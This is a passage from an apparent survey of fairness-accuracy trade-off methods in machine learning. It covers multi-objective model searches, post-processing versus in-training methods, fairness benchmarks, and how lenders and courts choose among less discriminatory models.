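On Adult, SHAP alone gave the highest MESD, whereas in the earlier GESD experiment on Recidivism, LIME was the explainer that showed a difference.

The MESD search uses NSGA-II over five settings of a neural network, then picks one model by the Chebyshev rule. Popoola and Sheppard compared that model with four alternatives on AUC, the equalised odds gap and MESD, using five splits of each of three datasets. It was undominated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, compared with 8 for adversarial debiasing, 7 each for an ordinary network and reweighing, and 3 for the reduction. None of the alternatives trains for MESD, so the comparison favours the search.

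### Choosing models on the test data

A larger problem is that both three-goal searches, as published, use test data to select models. In the GESD search, NSGA-II scores each candidate on the test set. *MESD* mentions a validation set once, but its algorithm calculates each candidate's AUC on the test data, and its reported results also come from test data. The test set can no longer give an unbiased estimate, because the search has already selected the models that did well on it.

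If the test set has 100 people per group and approval rates are near 50%, chance moves a measured parity gap by about 0.07 in either direction. If 20 models all had a true gap of 0.15 and independent errors, the lowest measured gap would typically be about 0.02. Real models make similar mistakes on the same records, so the effect is smaller, but picking the best measured result still makes a search look better than it is. The GESD search led in AUC on German Credit by 0.72 to 0.71, a difference well within what such selection could produce.

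FairRF avoids this by training on 50% of the records, scoring candidates on another 20%, and measuring the final models on the remaining 30%. One sentence in the paper refers to scoring on the test set, but the description of the procedure is clear that the search never uses those records. FairRF retrains the chosen candidates on the training and scoring records combined, which make up 70% of the data (the paper gives 80%), so a model that was undominated during the search may be dominated in the final results.

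### Improving every goal in one step

Gradient methods avoid training each candidate from scratch. Each goal has a gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so a step the opposite way lowers that loss. If the gradients for accuracy and fairness point in different directions, the step must lower both losses.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Désidéri published in 2012, looks for a direction that improves every objective at once. It considers all the weighted averages of the objectives' gradients, a set called their convex hull. For two gradients, this is the straight line segment between them. The algorithm finds the shortest vector in the set and moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction.

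Suppose the gradient of the log loss is (3, 1) and that of a fairness penalty is (−1, 1). Averages of the two have the form (4λ − 1, 1), where λ is the weight on the log loss. The shortest is (0, 1), with λ = 0.25. For a small step of size η, the losses change as follows:

| Gradient that the step follows | Change in log loss | Change in fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss only, (3, 1) | −10η | +2η |
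| Equal average, (1, 1) | −4η | 0 |
| Shortest vector, (0, 1) | −η | −η |

The shortest vector is perpendicular to the segment between the gradients, so both losses fall by the same amount. If one of the gradients is the shortest vector, the step follows that gradient alone, and the other loss falls at least as much.

This amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change at every step, so nobody has to set them. But the result still depends on the scale of the losses. A fairness penalty with small values has a small gradient, which tends to get most of the weight. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) therefore divides each goal's gradient by that goal's largest loss on the training data.

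### Why the algorithm can stop too early

The algorithm stops when the shortest vector is zero. The model is then Pareto stationary, which means that no small step lowers every loss. In a smooth problem without constraints, every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary model may not be Pareto optimal, because gradients only describe how the losses change near the current model.

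Suppose a model has a single weight w. At w = 1.5 its log loss is 0.50 and its fairness penalty is 0.16. A small increase in w lowers the penalty but raises the log loss, and a small decrease does the reverse, so an algorithm that only takes small steps that reduce both losses stops there. The model at w = 1.5 is dominated, because at w = 4 the log loss is 0.40 and the penalty is 0.10, but the algorithm cannot reach w = 4 without first raising the log loss.

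If all the losses are strictly convex, every Pareto-stationary model is also Pareto-optimal. If a better model existed, moving straight towards it would lower every loss from the start, but no direction does that at a stationary model. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Mondal and colleagues claim convergence to Pareto-optimal solutions in their abstract, but only to Pareto-stationary ones in their introduction. Their method adds some exploration when progress stalls, which may help it escape stationary models that are not optimal but does not guarantee it.

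### From one point to a whole front

Each run of multiple-gradient descent gives one model. Liu and Vicente's *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* extends the method to find a whole front. Their algorithm estimates each gradient from a random batch of records, so two runs from the same model end in different places. It starts with a list of five random models. In each round, it adds slightly altered copies of every model, runs a few gradient steps several times from each, and deletes the dominated models. It stops when the list exceeds 1,500 models or the sequence of steps leading to any one model exceeds 1,000.

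Their fairness loss is the squared covariance between the protected attribute and the score. For two groups, this equals a constant times the squared difference in their average scores, so it does not depend on the approval threshold, like the surrogates that Lohaus and colleagues criticised. On the Adult data, it still tracked the real parity gap. On the test-data front, a logistic regression could almost close the gap between men and women while losing about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

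The surrogate was less reliable on COMPAS, where Liu and Vicente aimed for equal error rates among people who did not reoffend. Their most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the Black defendants in this group and 17.5% of the white defendants. When the surrogate reached zero, the rates were still 28% and 23%. They trained and tested on the same records, so these figures may be optimistic.

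Liu and Vicente compared their method with a series of limits on the covariance, using 40 datasets. The limits gave slightly more accurate fronts, but Liu and Vicente's fronts had fewer holes, larger hypervolumes and took less computing time per undominated model. Between 70% and 80% of the models from the limits were dominated. Since both losses are convex here, varying their weights could also have covered the front, so the method's advantage is mainly speed and even coverage. The algorithm can also handle a third goal. On the Adult dataset, closing the gap between men and women did not conflict with closing the gaps between races.

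Liu and Vicente give a guarantee for reaching a single point on the front, but they know of no guarantee for finding the whole front under reasonable assumptions.

### Asking for a particular compromise

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, found that multiple-gradient descent ended at essentially the same solution wherever it started. Their method lets the user specify a ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss. At first, training lowers whichever loss is too high for that ratio. Once the ratio is about right, the method uses multiple-gradient descent to reduce both losses and the distance from the requested ratio together.

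Small batches are a problem for fairness because a batch may contain nobody from some group. Du and colleagues therefore average each gradient over recent steps. They also ignore the gradients of weights close to zero, since in a large network these can obscure the useful part of the comparison.

The method was tested on predicting whether online comments are toxic, with race as the protected attribute. The table compares it with a weighted sum for four of the six requested ratios. The equalised odds gap here is the sum of every group's distance from the overall rates.

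| Fairness loss : classification loss | Weighted sum: accuracy, gap | Du and colleagues: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 74.8%, 7.4 | 73.2%, 7.9 |
| 1 : 1 | 74.4%, 5.9 | 72.1%, 3.5 |
| 1 : 2 | 74.1%, 5.1 | 70.8%, 2.6 |
| 1 : 3 | 50.8%, 0.1 | 69.8%, 2.6 |

The weighted sum jumps from an accurate model to a nearly useless one, much like the jump between classifiers A and C in the earlier example. Du and colleagues' method finds models in between, but at 2 : 1 its model is both less accurate and less fair than the weighted sum's. The method's test-set hypervolume was 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the weighted sum and 0.72 for Exact Pareto Optimization, an earlier method that also follows a requested ratio. Du and colleagues set the reference point to favour fairness, and a different one could reverse the small lead over Exact Pareto Optimization.

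### Letting a fairness metric choose the weights

BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarisation), a method by Tanji and colleagues, returns a single model from the front between the groups' losses. The lower level trains the model to minimise a weighted sum of those losses, while the upper level adjusts the weights to improve a fairness metric that the user names.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, group A's loss is (w − 1)², group B's is (w − 3)², and the unfairness is (w − 2.4)². Training with equal group weights gives w = 2. Weights of 0.3 on group A and 0.7 on group B give w = 2.4, which removes the unfairness. Trying every pair of group weights would mean retraining the model each time. BADR instead estimates how a small change in the group weights would shift the trained model and so change the unfairness. It updates the model, this estimate and the group weights together in one run.

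The theory requires strongly convex losses, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Even then, fairness as a function of the weights can have several local minima, so BADR may settle on a poor one. BADR also searches only the front between group losses, which limits what it can achieve. If a bank could predict every repayment perfectly, that front would contain only the perfect predictor. BADR would return that predictor whichever fairness metric the user chose, and the predictor's parity gap would equal the difference in base rates between the groups.

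On 102 samples of US census data, unfairness, measured by how differently the model treats similar people, was 0.295 with BADR and 0.343 with equal group weights. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.3% against 76.4%. All the methods compared produce models on the front between group losses, so the results do not show how BADR compares with reductions or adversarial training.

### What each search costs

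The methods differ most in what they get from each training run:

| Method | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums or limits | One run per weight or limit | One model per run, often duplicates or dominated |
| NSGA-II over settings | One run per candidate, about 200 in FairRF | A front among the candidates |
| Liu and Vicente | Many short runs from a shared list | A front of up to about 1,500 models |
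| Du and colleagues | One run per requested ratio | One model per ratio |
| BADR | One run per fairness metric | One model |

Finding a whole front in one run can still take a lot of computation and memory. Liu and Vicente's algorithm stores every model on its list and restarts training from each one. This works for a logistic regression with about a hundred weights, but 1,500 copies of a large neural network would be impractical. Multiple-gradient descent also needs a separate gradient for each goal at every step.

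In the three-goal searches, the explanations can take more computation than the training. Testing one candidate on 100 people and 20 altered copies of each takes 2,100 SHAP explanations and 2,100 LIME explanations. Popoola and Sheppard suggest a faster explainer such as FastSHAP. A bank could also calculate explanation stability only for candidates that already do well on accuracy and the parity gap, but it would then miss models that are undominated only because their explanations are equally stable across groups.

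## Which methods do best when compared on equal terms?

Ferrara's thesis repeats the common view that methods which build fairness into training usually reach the best trade-off between utility and fairness. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. It has a reputation as a crude baseline, and in the 2018 tests of the reduction it sometimes made more errors than the methods it was compared with.

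Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trace post-processing's reputation for doing worse than other methods to two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually made post-processing equalise the groups' error rates exactly, while the competing methods could leave a gap. The methods also started from different models, so one built on boosted trees could beat one built on logistic regression for reasons unrelated to fairness. Hardt co-invented the post-processing method, so he has a stake in the result, but the comparison is unusually thorough.

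### Undoing a fairness constraint

Cruz and Hardt wrote post-processing as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly, so that it could have the same slack as competing methods. Moving a group's threshold changes its false-positive and true-positive rates together, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives rates in between. The program picks one achievable pair of rates for each group to minimise total error, provided that no two groups differ by more than the slack, r, on either rate. With r = 0, every group needs the same pair, so the groups that the model predicts well get worse rates than they could have, often through random decisions. In one of their examples, a slack of 0.05 removed the need for randomness.

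Cruz and Hardt deal with the different starting models by "unprocessing" each one. They take a model, whether or not it was trained for fairness, and choose the group thresholds that minimise error with no limit on the gap. The bank's models 1 and 4 illustrate the idea, although Cruz and Hardt use the equalised odds gap, not the parity gap. Model 1 has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.25, and model 4 has 0.74 and 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If resetting model 4's thresholds gave an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.22, model 1 would be more accurate when neither model had a fairness limit, so its scores would probably separate good borrowers from bad ones better. Cruz and Hardt hypothesise that model 1, with its thresholds set for a gap of 0.05, would then be at least as accurate as model 4.

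Hardt and colleagues had proved part of this in 2016, showing that if a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error, post-processing them is close to optimal among all predictors with equal error rates. But other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does badly, so it was unclear how well it would do on real data.

### One model against a thousand

Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods: two that edit the data before training, both versions of the reduction, and FairGBM. This gave 20 combinations, including the four models without a fairness method, and they trained each with 50 random settings. The data were five prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records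 each. Race was the protected attribute, with four groups in one set of runs and two in another. With a smaller medical survey added, there were 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

In each scenario, they picked the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for permitted gaps at intervals of 0.01 and measured the results on test data. In every scenario, this one model matched or dominated all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. Finding the thresholds was also fast, usually taking a few seconds once the model had scored the data, whereas the reductions took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

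On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. This is weak evidence that fairness training improves the scores, because the winners were always boosted trees and five of the six kinds of boosted-tree model included a fairness method. One of those five would usually win even if all six were equally good. Still, the recipe is to take the best available scores from any source, including models trained with a fairness method.

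Some scenarios also left little for any method to correct. With two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide, so methods described as "matched" could still differ.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also supports the main finding. It splits ordinary in-training methods into two steps, first training a model only for performance and then adjusting its predictions for fairness. The adjusted models performed almost exactly like those trained for fairness from the start.

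### When the group is unavailable

Group-specific thresholds require each applicant's protected attribute when a decision is made. *ABCFair* describes this as often infeasible in practice, and a US lender that set such thresholds would be openly treating groups differently. Many in-training methods need the attribute only during training. Cruz and Hardt's comparison therefore did not equalise the information each method needs about an applicant, although it did equalise the starting models and the permitted gaps.

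Some post-processing methods work without the protected attribute. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) tests several of them on the Law School and COMPAS datasets. Like the rule with a weight on q that Menon and Williamson derived, these methods can adjust for group only as far as the other features reveal it. Nobody appears to have run a comparison as large as Cruz and Hardt's without the attribute, so it is still unclear which method is best for a lender.

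Other institutions can only post-process. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a large Canadian college whose early warning system belongs to a vendor. The researchers could not run their tests on the vendor's model, so they built a replica and applied six post-processing methods to its outputs. One method gave small groups extreme classifications. Another, which fits a separate model to each group, fell back towards the pooled model when a group had few records.

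Group thresholds equalise decisions but leave the scores unchanged. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the decision, the thresholds have no effect unless the officer uses them. Defrance and colleagues report that methods designed for yes-or-no decisions do worse when judged on scores.

### Benchmarks of other methods

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) by Han and colleagues compares only methods that act during training. These include penalties on the difference in average scores, two kinds of adversary, and a penalty called HSIC, which measures statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute. In its simplest form, HSIC is the squared covariance that Liu and Vicente used. More flexible forms also detect differences in the shapes of the groups' score distributions.

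Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. To combine the results, they divided each one by that of an ordinary network on the same data. HSIC had the best overall trade-off between utility and fairness, with its clearest lead on tabular data and weaker results on images. Fairness varied much more than utility from run to run during training, so a team's conclusions can depend on when it stops training. Han and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold every 50 steps and stopped when it fell below 0.00001.

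FFB doesn't test post-processing, so it doesn't show that training for fairness beats adjusting thresholds. Cruz and Hardt's study has no fairness method in common with FFB, so it doesn't show that thresholds beat HSIC, one of the methods FFB tests.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, criticise FFB for too little tuning and *ABCFair* for using fixed settings. They compared 12 methods on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and skin lesions. They chose the baseline with unusual care, training many ordinary networks and recording the best accuracy any of them reached for each group. The baseline was the network closest to both records. For example, if the records were 90% and 84%, a network with 89% and 83% would be chosen over one with 90% and 80%. A fairness method counted as fully successful only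 if it narrowed the accuracy gap without lowering accuracy for either group.

Most of the fairness methods did not clearly beat this baseline. The exception was a combination of data augmentations (altered copies of the training images), which improved parity without losing utility. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network's weights) and its learning rate affected both parity and utility, while the network's depth mattered less. These results are consistent with Cruz and Hardt's conclusion that a well-tuned ordinary model is hard to beat. They do not test thresholds alone, because the baseline already benefits from a selection rule that takes each group into account.

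Other benchmarks from 2026 are more mixed:

- *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies one post-processing method in eight evaluations, including agricultural lending. Among pairs of a model and a domain, it reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 with a starting parity gap above 0.2. It increased disparity in 3 of the 4 with a gap below 0.05.
- *FairSelect* (2026) finds that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and that combinations of methods did better more often.
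- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tried 25 settings for each version of the reduction on synthetic tabular data, and the trade-offs changed only slightly.

Sampling error can explain why corrections did harm when gaps were small. If a team sets thresholds on 500 people per group with approval rates near 50%, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 0.03, so correcting a true gap of 0.02 can easily make it larger. Cruz and Hardt's census tasks largely avoid this problem because they had over half a million records each. The success of combinations in *FairSelect* is harder to judge, because a search over many combinations will find some that look good by luck.

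### How to compare two fronts

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, propose judging a method by its whole set of models. They use five indicators, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

- the hypervolume;
- the number of undominated models, relative to the method with the most;
- the share of a method's models that are undominated;
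- evenness, which falls when some undominated models have many close neighbours and others have few;
- spread, the share of the ideal front's range that the models cover, averaged over the goals.

They draw the five values on a radar chart, with one axis per indicator, and use the area of the resulting shape as an overall score. They tested this on three sets of medical images, comparing two systems on each:

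| Dataset | Hypervolume, system 1 | Hypervolume, system 2 | Area, system 1 | Area, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Glaucoma scans | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On the glaucoma scans, system 1 has the better hypervolume and system 2 has the larger radar-chart area. Özbulak and colleagues rely on the area, which is hard to defend because it depends on the arbitrary order of the axes. The area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring values. On the chest X-rays, the two systems score 0.29 and 0.26 with the published order, but 0.25 and 0.26 with the order spread, hypervolume, evenness, share and number, so the other system wins. The area also increases with the number of models, which a method can raise by training more of them.

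Hypervolume can also give a useless model a substantial score. The last glaucoma model of each system has an accuracy of 0.54, an F1 of 0.70 and no gaps, the same figures as a model that diagnoses glaucoma in everyone. If the reference point has the worst possible value on every goal, as the framework suggests, this model alone has a hypervolume of 0.54. Setting the reference point's accuracy just below that of always giving the same answer would leave such models with almost no credit. The separate indicators are still worth reporting, because two fronts with the same hypervolume may differ in whether they include a model near the compromise a hospital wants.

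The published table gives no margins of error for these indicators. Cruz and Hardt use the bootstrap, which resamples the test records many times and records how much the results vary. This captures random variation from the test set but not from training. When Han and colleagues checked which datasets show bias, they repeated training on ten different splits, which captures both. A team can compare two methods by calculating the difference between their hypervolumes on each split. Suppose one method leads by 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and −0.02 on five splits. Its average lead is 0.012, but the standard error is also about 0.012, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Because the splits share records, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

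The framework also distinguishes between choosing models on a validation set and choosing them on the test set, as the published three-goal searches wrongly did. Only the retinal experiment used the stricter validation-set procedure.

### Why many published gains are weak

German Credit has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975, and Cruz and Hardt left it out partly because coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. In a test set of 200 people, about 62 are in the smaller gender group, so the parity gap of about 7 points that Han and colleagues measured corresponds to fewer than five people's decisions. Even so, FairX, CEC, MESD and CFA all rely partly on this dataset.

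Han and colleagues consider COMPAS suitable for testing fairness methods because it shows a clear gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt refused to use it because earlier work found measurement biases and leakage of the label into the features. Leakage would also explain the suspiciously high F1 in the FairX experiments. Both judgements can be right, because a dataset can have a stable gap for a method to close and still have labels that make the results meaningless.

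Adult uses census data from the 1990s. Ding and colleagues, who built newer census tasks in 2021 to replace it, found that the size of the measured gaps depends on Adult's income cut-off. However, Han and colleagues advise against using three of the five newer tasks for comparisons by gender or race, because the ordinary network's gaps are too small. On the task of predicting who moves house, the parity gap between men and women was 0.18 percentage points.

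Another weakness is that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of baselines from 2016 to 2019, as Defrance and colleagues observe. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported in five papers differ by up to 17 points on Adult and nine on German Credit. Differences in data preparation can therefore change accuracy by far more than the gain a paper attributes to its method.

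Fairea, a benchmark described in *ABCFair*, overrides a model's decisions at random until they are fair. If the bank approved a random half of its applicants and used model 1 for the rest, its accuracy would be 0.65 and its gap 0.125. A fairness method is useful only if it does better than this.

Many papers also compare only one model per method. CFA's overall score, for example, combines its goals in fixed proportions, and a different weighting could change which method ranks first. Counting how often each method wins across many weightings, as Germino and colleagues did, is better, but it still favours methods trained for the metric being used.

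### Explanation goals and language models

None of the large comparisons includes explainability as a goal. *ABCFair* lists eight fairness benchmarks, including itself, and compares their labels, methods, fairness metrics and protected attributes, but not whether they cover explanations. Cruz and Hardt, Han and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues measure only utility and outcome fairness. Özbulak and colleagues' framework accepts any metric, but their experiments use only outcome gaps.

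Cruz and Hardt's result is unlikely to carry over unchanged to explanation goals. Group thresholds don't change the model's scores, so they don't change the SHAP attributions of those scores or any difference in attributions between groups. Post-processing can therefore close an outcome gap but not an explanation gap in the scores. A fair test would apply group thresholds to a well-tuned ordinary model, train EDiff or CEC models over a range of weights, and compare the fronts on large datasets with several splits. The ordinary model may still do well, since leaving out the protected attribute makes EDiff zero.

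There is less evidence on language models as classifiers. Han and colleagues used the language model BERT to turn online comments into vectors, then trained a small network to label the comments as toxic or not. The fairness penalties produced trade-offs broadly like those on tabular data.

Tan and colleagues asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to classify photographs without any training on the task, for example by whether the person had wavy hair. These models were more accurate on average than the specially trained networks but still had gaps between groups. Larger versions were not reliably fairer, and the Llama models were especially prone to dataset-specific biases. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares language models with eight conventional bias-mitigation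 methods and does not find that the language models replace them.

Group thresholds could in principle work for language models too. They can't be applied to a bare "yes" or "no", but a developer who can see the probability the model gives to "yes" can use it as a score. The 2016 theorem would then apply only if that probability were close to the true chance of a positive label. Cruz and Hardt suggest that scores from boosted trees roughly meet this condition on census data, but they did not test text or images.

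## Who chooses among the trade-offs, and by what rule?

A search for the Pareto front ends with several models, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one of them. Suppose a bank is left with five, which it tested on 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Of these, 60 borrowers in group A and 40 in group B had repaid their loans.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Approved in A | Approved in B |
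|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 60% | 36% |
| Q | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 57% | 39% |
| R | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 54% | 42% |
| S | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% | 44% |
| T | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 44% | 42% |

### Five rules applied to one front

If the bank sets weights beforehand, say 0.8 on error and 0.2 on the gap, it gets Q. With those weights, it will give up one point of accuracy only if the gap shrinks by at least four. Moving from P to Q loses one point of accuracy and narrows the gap by six, but moving from Q to R loses two points and narrows it by another six, which is only three for each point lost.

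If the bank has to meet the four-fifths rule, it chooses S, the most accurate model whose approval rate for group B is at least 80% of the rate for group A. R narrowly fails the rule, with a ratio of 78%.

A bank that wants a balanced compromise can rescale both goals and apply the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, which picks the model whose worse score is lowest. Here that is R, which scores 0.30 on accuracy and 0.45 on the gap. Nobody has to choose the weights, but the result depends on which models are at the ends of the front. Adding a model that approves everyone, with an accuracy of 0.50 and no gap, changes the balanced choice to S, even though no bank would use the added model.

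Putting the worst-off group first means choosing the model with the highest accuracy for whichever group it predicts less well. That model is P, which is 78% accurate for group B. P also has the widest gap in approvals, because every step along this front towards equal approval rates adds errors in both groups. If "worst-off" meant the group with the lowest approval rate, the choice under the same principle would be S.

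The bank can also ask people to look at the models before choosing. Suppose they compare the decisions and find that S refuses four more good borrowers in group A than R does and approves two more defaulters in group B, but no more good borrowers in group B. S then halves the gap only by making more mistakes, so they might reasonably keep R, even though R fails the four-fifths rule.

### The worst-off group first

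*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) turns the worst-off rule into a training method. Like BADR, the method works on the Pareto front between the groups' losses, and it picks the model whose highest group loss is lowest. It trains on a weighted sum of the group losses, raises the weights of the groups whose loss is at or above the lowest worst-group loss so far, and trains again.

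Martinez and colleagues prove that any model with equal losses in every group is at least as bad for each group as the minimax model, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. If the minimax model still leaves a gap, closing it hurts the better-off groups and helps no group. They call this unnecessary harm and leave policymakers to decide whether to close the gap.

They tested the method on predicting deaths in intensive care from doctors' notes, using eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

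| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Network that samples all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax network | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Minimax network, then post-processed for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The last row shows the harm they warn about, since equalising accuracy lowered the overall figure without helping the worst group. The ordinary network did badly on patients who died, so much of the large gain in the worst group probably comes from predicting more deaths, which a lower threshold would also do.

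On the Adult dataset, the method changed little, raising accuracy for men, the worse-off group by this measure, from 80.5% to 81.0%. Women's incomes are easier to predict because fewer women earn above the cut-off, but few people worried about sex discrimination in income predictions would call men the worst-off group. The rule also assumes that the labels are trustworthy, and Tanji and colleagues object that its effect on any particular fairness metric is unpredictable.

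### Choosing after seeing the options

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) have people choose the weights after they have seen the Pareto front. An evolutionary search first looks for models with different trade-offs between F1 and four fairness metrics. People then examine which metrics conflict and what harm might follow from favouring one of them. Once they agree on weights, the computer returns the model with the best weighted sum.

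One example uses law school admissions and two imaginary parties, a university that wants high academic standards and a committee that wants more diversity. The parties start with equal weights on F1 and the parity gap. They then compare two models with similar error, one chosen for parity and one for individual fairness, which here means giving similar predictions to people with the same true label. The parity model accepts 13% of Black applicants and the other accepts 8%, but the parity model also accepts more who are labelled unqualified in the data. The parties worry that these students will struggle and that their results will count against later Black applicants, so they change the weights to 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for parity and 0.3 for individual fairness.

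The example shows how information about consequences could change a choice, but no real university or committee took part. The procedure includes no reason for setting the new weights at 0.2 and 0.3 rather than the reverse. Its final step is still a weighted sum, so it can miss compromises on non-convex parts of the front. A team does seem to lose little by choosing its metric later, because the hypervolumes from searching on all the metrics together had a correlation of 0.991 with those from searching on each metric separately.

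### Counting what happens after the decision

The law school parties worried about later effects, which a front calculated from past records leaves out. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) asks when a fairer model that looks like a compromise beforehand turns out better for both the lender and the applicants.

Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. A loan to someone with an 82% chance loses 0.08 on average. But if repaying raises that person's chance to 90%, a second loan is worth 0.40 on average. The bank makes the second loan only if the first is repaid, which happens 82% of the time, so the expected gain from it is 0.33. If the bank had refused the first loan, it would have earned nothing on either.

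Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, for white and Black consumers. They measured unfairness as the rejection rate of the group rejected more often. In the simulation, a default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. The table shows the fairness weights that were mistakes, meaning that some higher weight was at least as good for both sides and better for one.

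| Points gained by repaying | Dominated fairness weights | Approval threshold for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change. When unfairness was instead measured as the gap between the groups' rejection rates, training also raised the threshold for white applicants. The lender's later loss was then lowest with no weight on fairness. So the case for a fairer model depended on choosing a fairness measure that improves only by helping the worse-off group.

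These results rest on assumed score changes and a single later round of lending. The comparison also leaves out losses on the first round of loans, which could be large at a threshold of 550. If the lender measures its loss by accuracy, a later gain in accuracy may reflect harm to applicants. In one simulation where scores could only fall, lending to more Black applicants led to more defaults, which lowered their scores. The lender then became more accurate because it was easier to refuse them correctly.

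### The less discriminatory alternative

One part of the effects test in US law resembles a search of the front. Under the test, a practice can be unlawful because of its disparate impact on a protected group. The firm can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but the practice may still be unlawful if an alternative would meet that need with less disparity. When the practice is a model, lawyers call the alternative a less discriminatory algorithm, or LDA.

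On a strict reading, the rule excludes only dominated models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines an LDA as a model that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on one of these counts. It gives a statistical test of whether one exists. None of the bank's five models is an LDA for another by that definition. A looser reading allows some loss of performance, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds that recur in practice. If the bank is using P, they lead to three different models:

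| What counts as good enough | Lowest accuracy allowed | Fairest model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No loss at all | 0.80 | P |
| Within two points of the current model | 0.78 | Q |
| Within the current model's 95% confidence interval | 0.745 | R |
| Better than the bank's previous system, which had 0.73 | above 0.73 | S |

The confidence interval is a poor standard because it depends on the size of the test set, so testing on more borrowers would reduce the bank's duty to change. With 20,000 borrowers instead of 200, the lowest accuracy allowed would be 0.795, and the bank could keep P.

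*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to look for less discriminatory algorithms before anyone sues. Many models can predict about equally well and still differ in their disparities, so the paper concludes that a less discriminatory algorithm exists in nearly all cases where a model has a disparate impact. This conclusion is plausible for a firm that trained only one model, but less so for one that has already searched widely and accepts no loss of accuracy.

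Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) search for fairer linear models with an exact optimisation method that either finds one within the lender's performance limits or proves that none exists. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely numerical definition is inadequate, because a model that looks better on past data may not be better on new applicants. They would have courts ask whether a search was reasonable. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes related proposals to limit the search by time and resources.

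### How lenders search

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of actual practice, drawn from interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance. Most interviewees who discussed searching for fairer models described "drop-one" analysis, which removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance, which amounts to limiting the loss of accuracy and minimising disparity within that limit.

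Others allowed no loss of performance. One vendor said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another noted that the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it. It is hard to see why they would accept a loss of that size as a model ages but reject a smaller one in exchange for less disparity.

The fairness team usually only advises. An executive can decide that a fairer model is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk. Many firms also keep protected attributes away from the people who build models, for fear of openly treating groups differently. Builders may learn only that their model failed, without seeing the analysis. Some firms were comfortable using the attributes to choose among finished models, which suits the evolutionary searches better than the reductions. However, one engineer reported using adversarial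 networks and found them far more effective than drop-one analysis.

The interviewees said that regular inspections by regulators drove this work much more than private lawsuits did. The sample included no small lenders, and the interviews took place before the main regulator changed its position.

### Where the law stands

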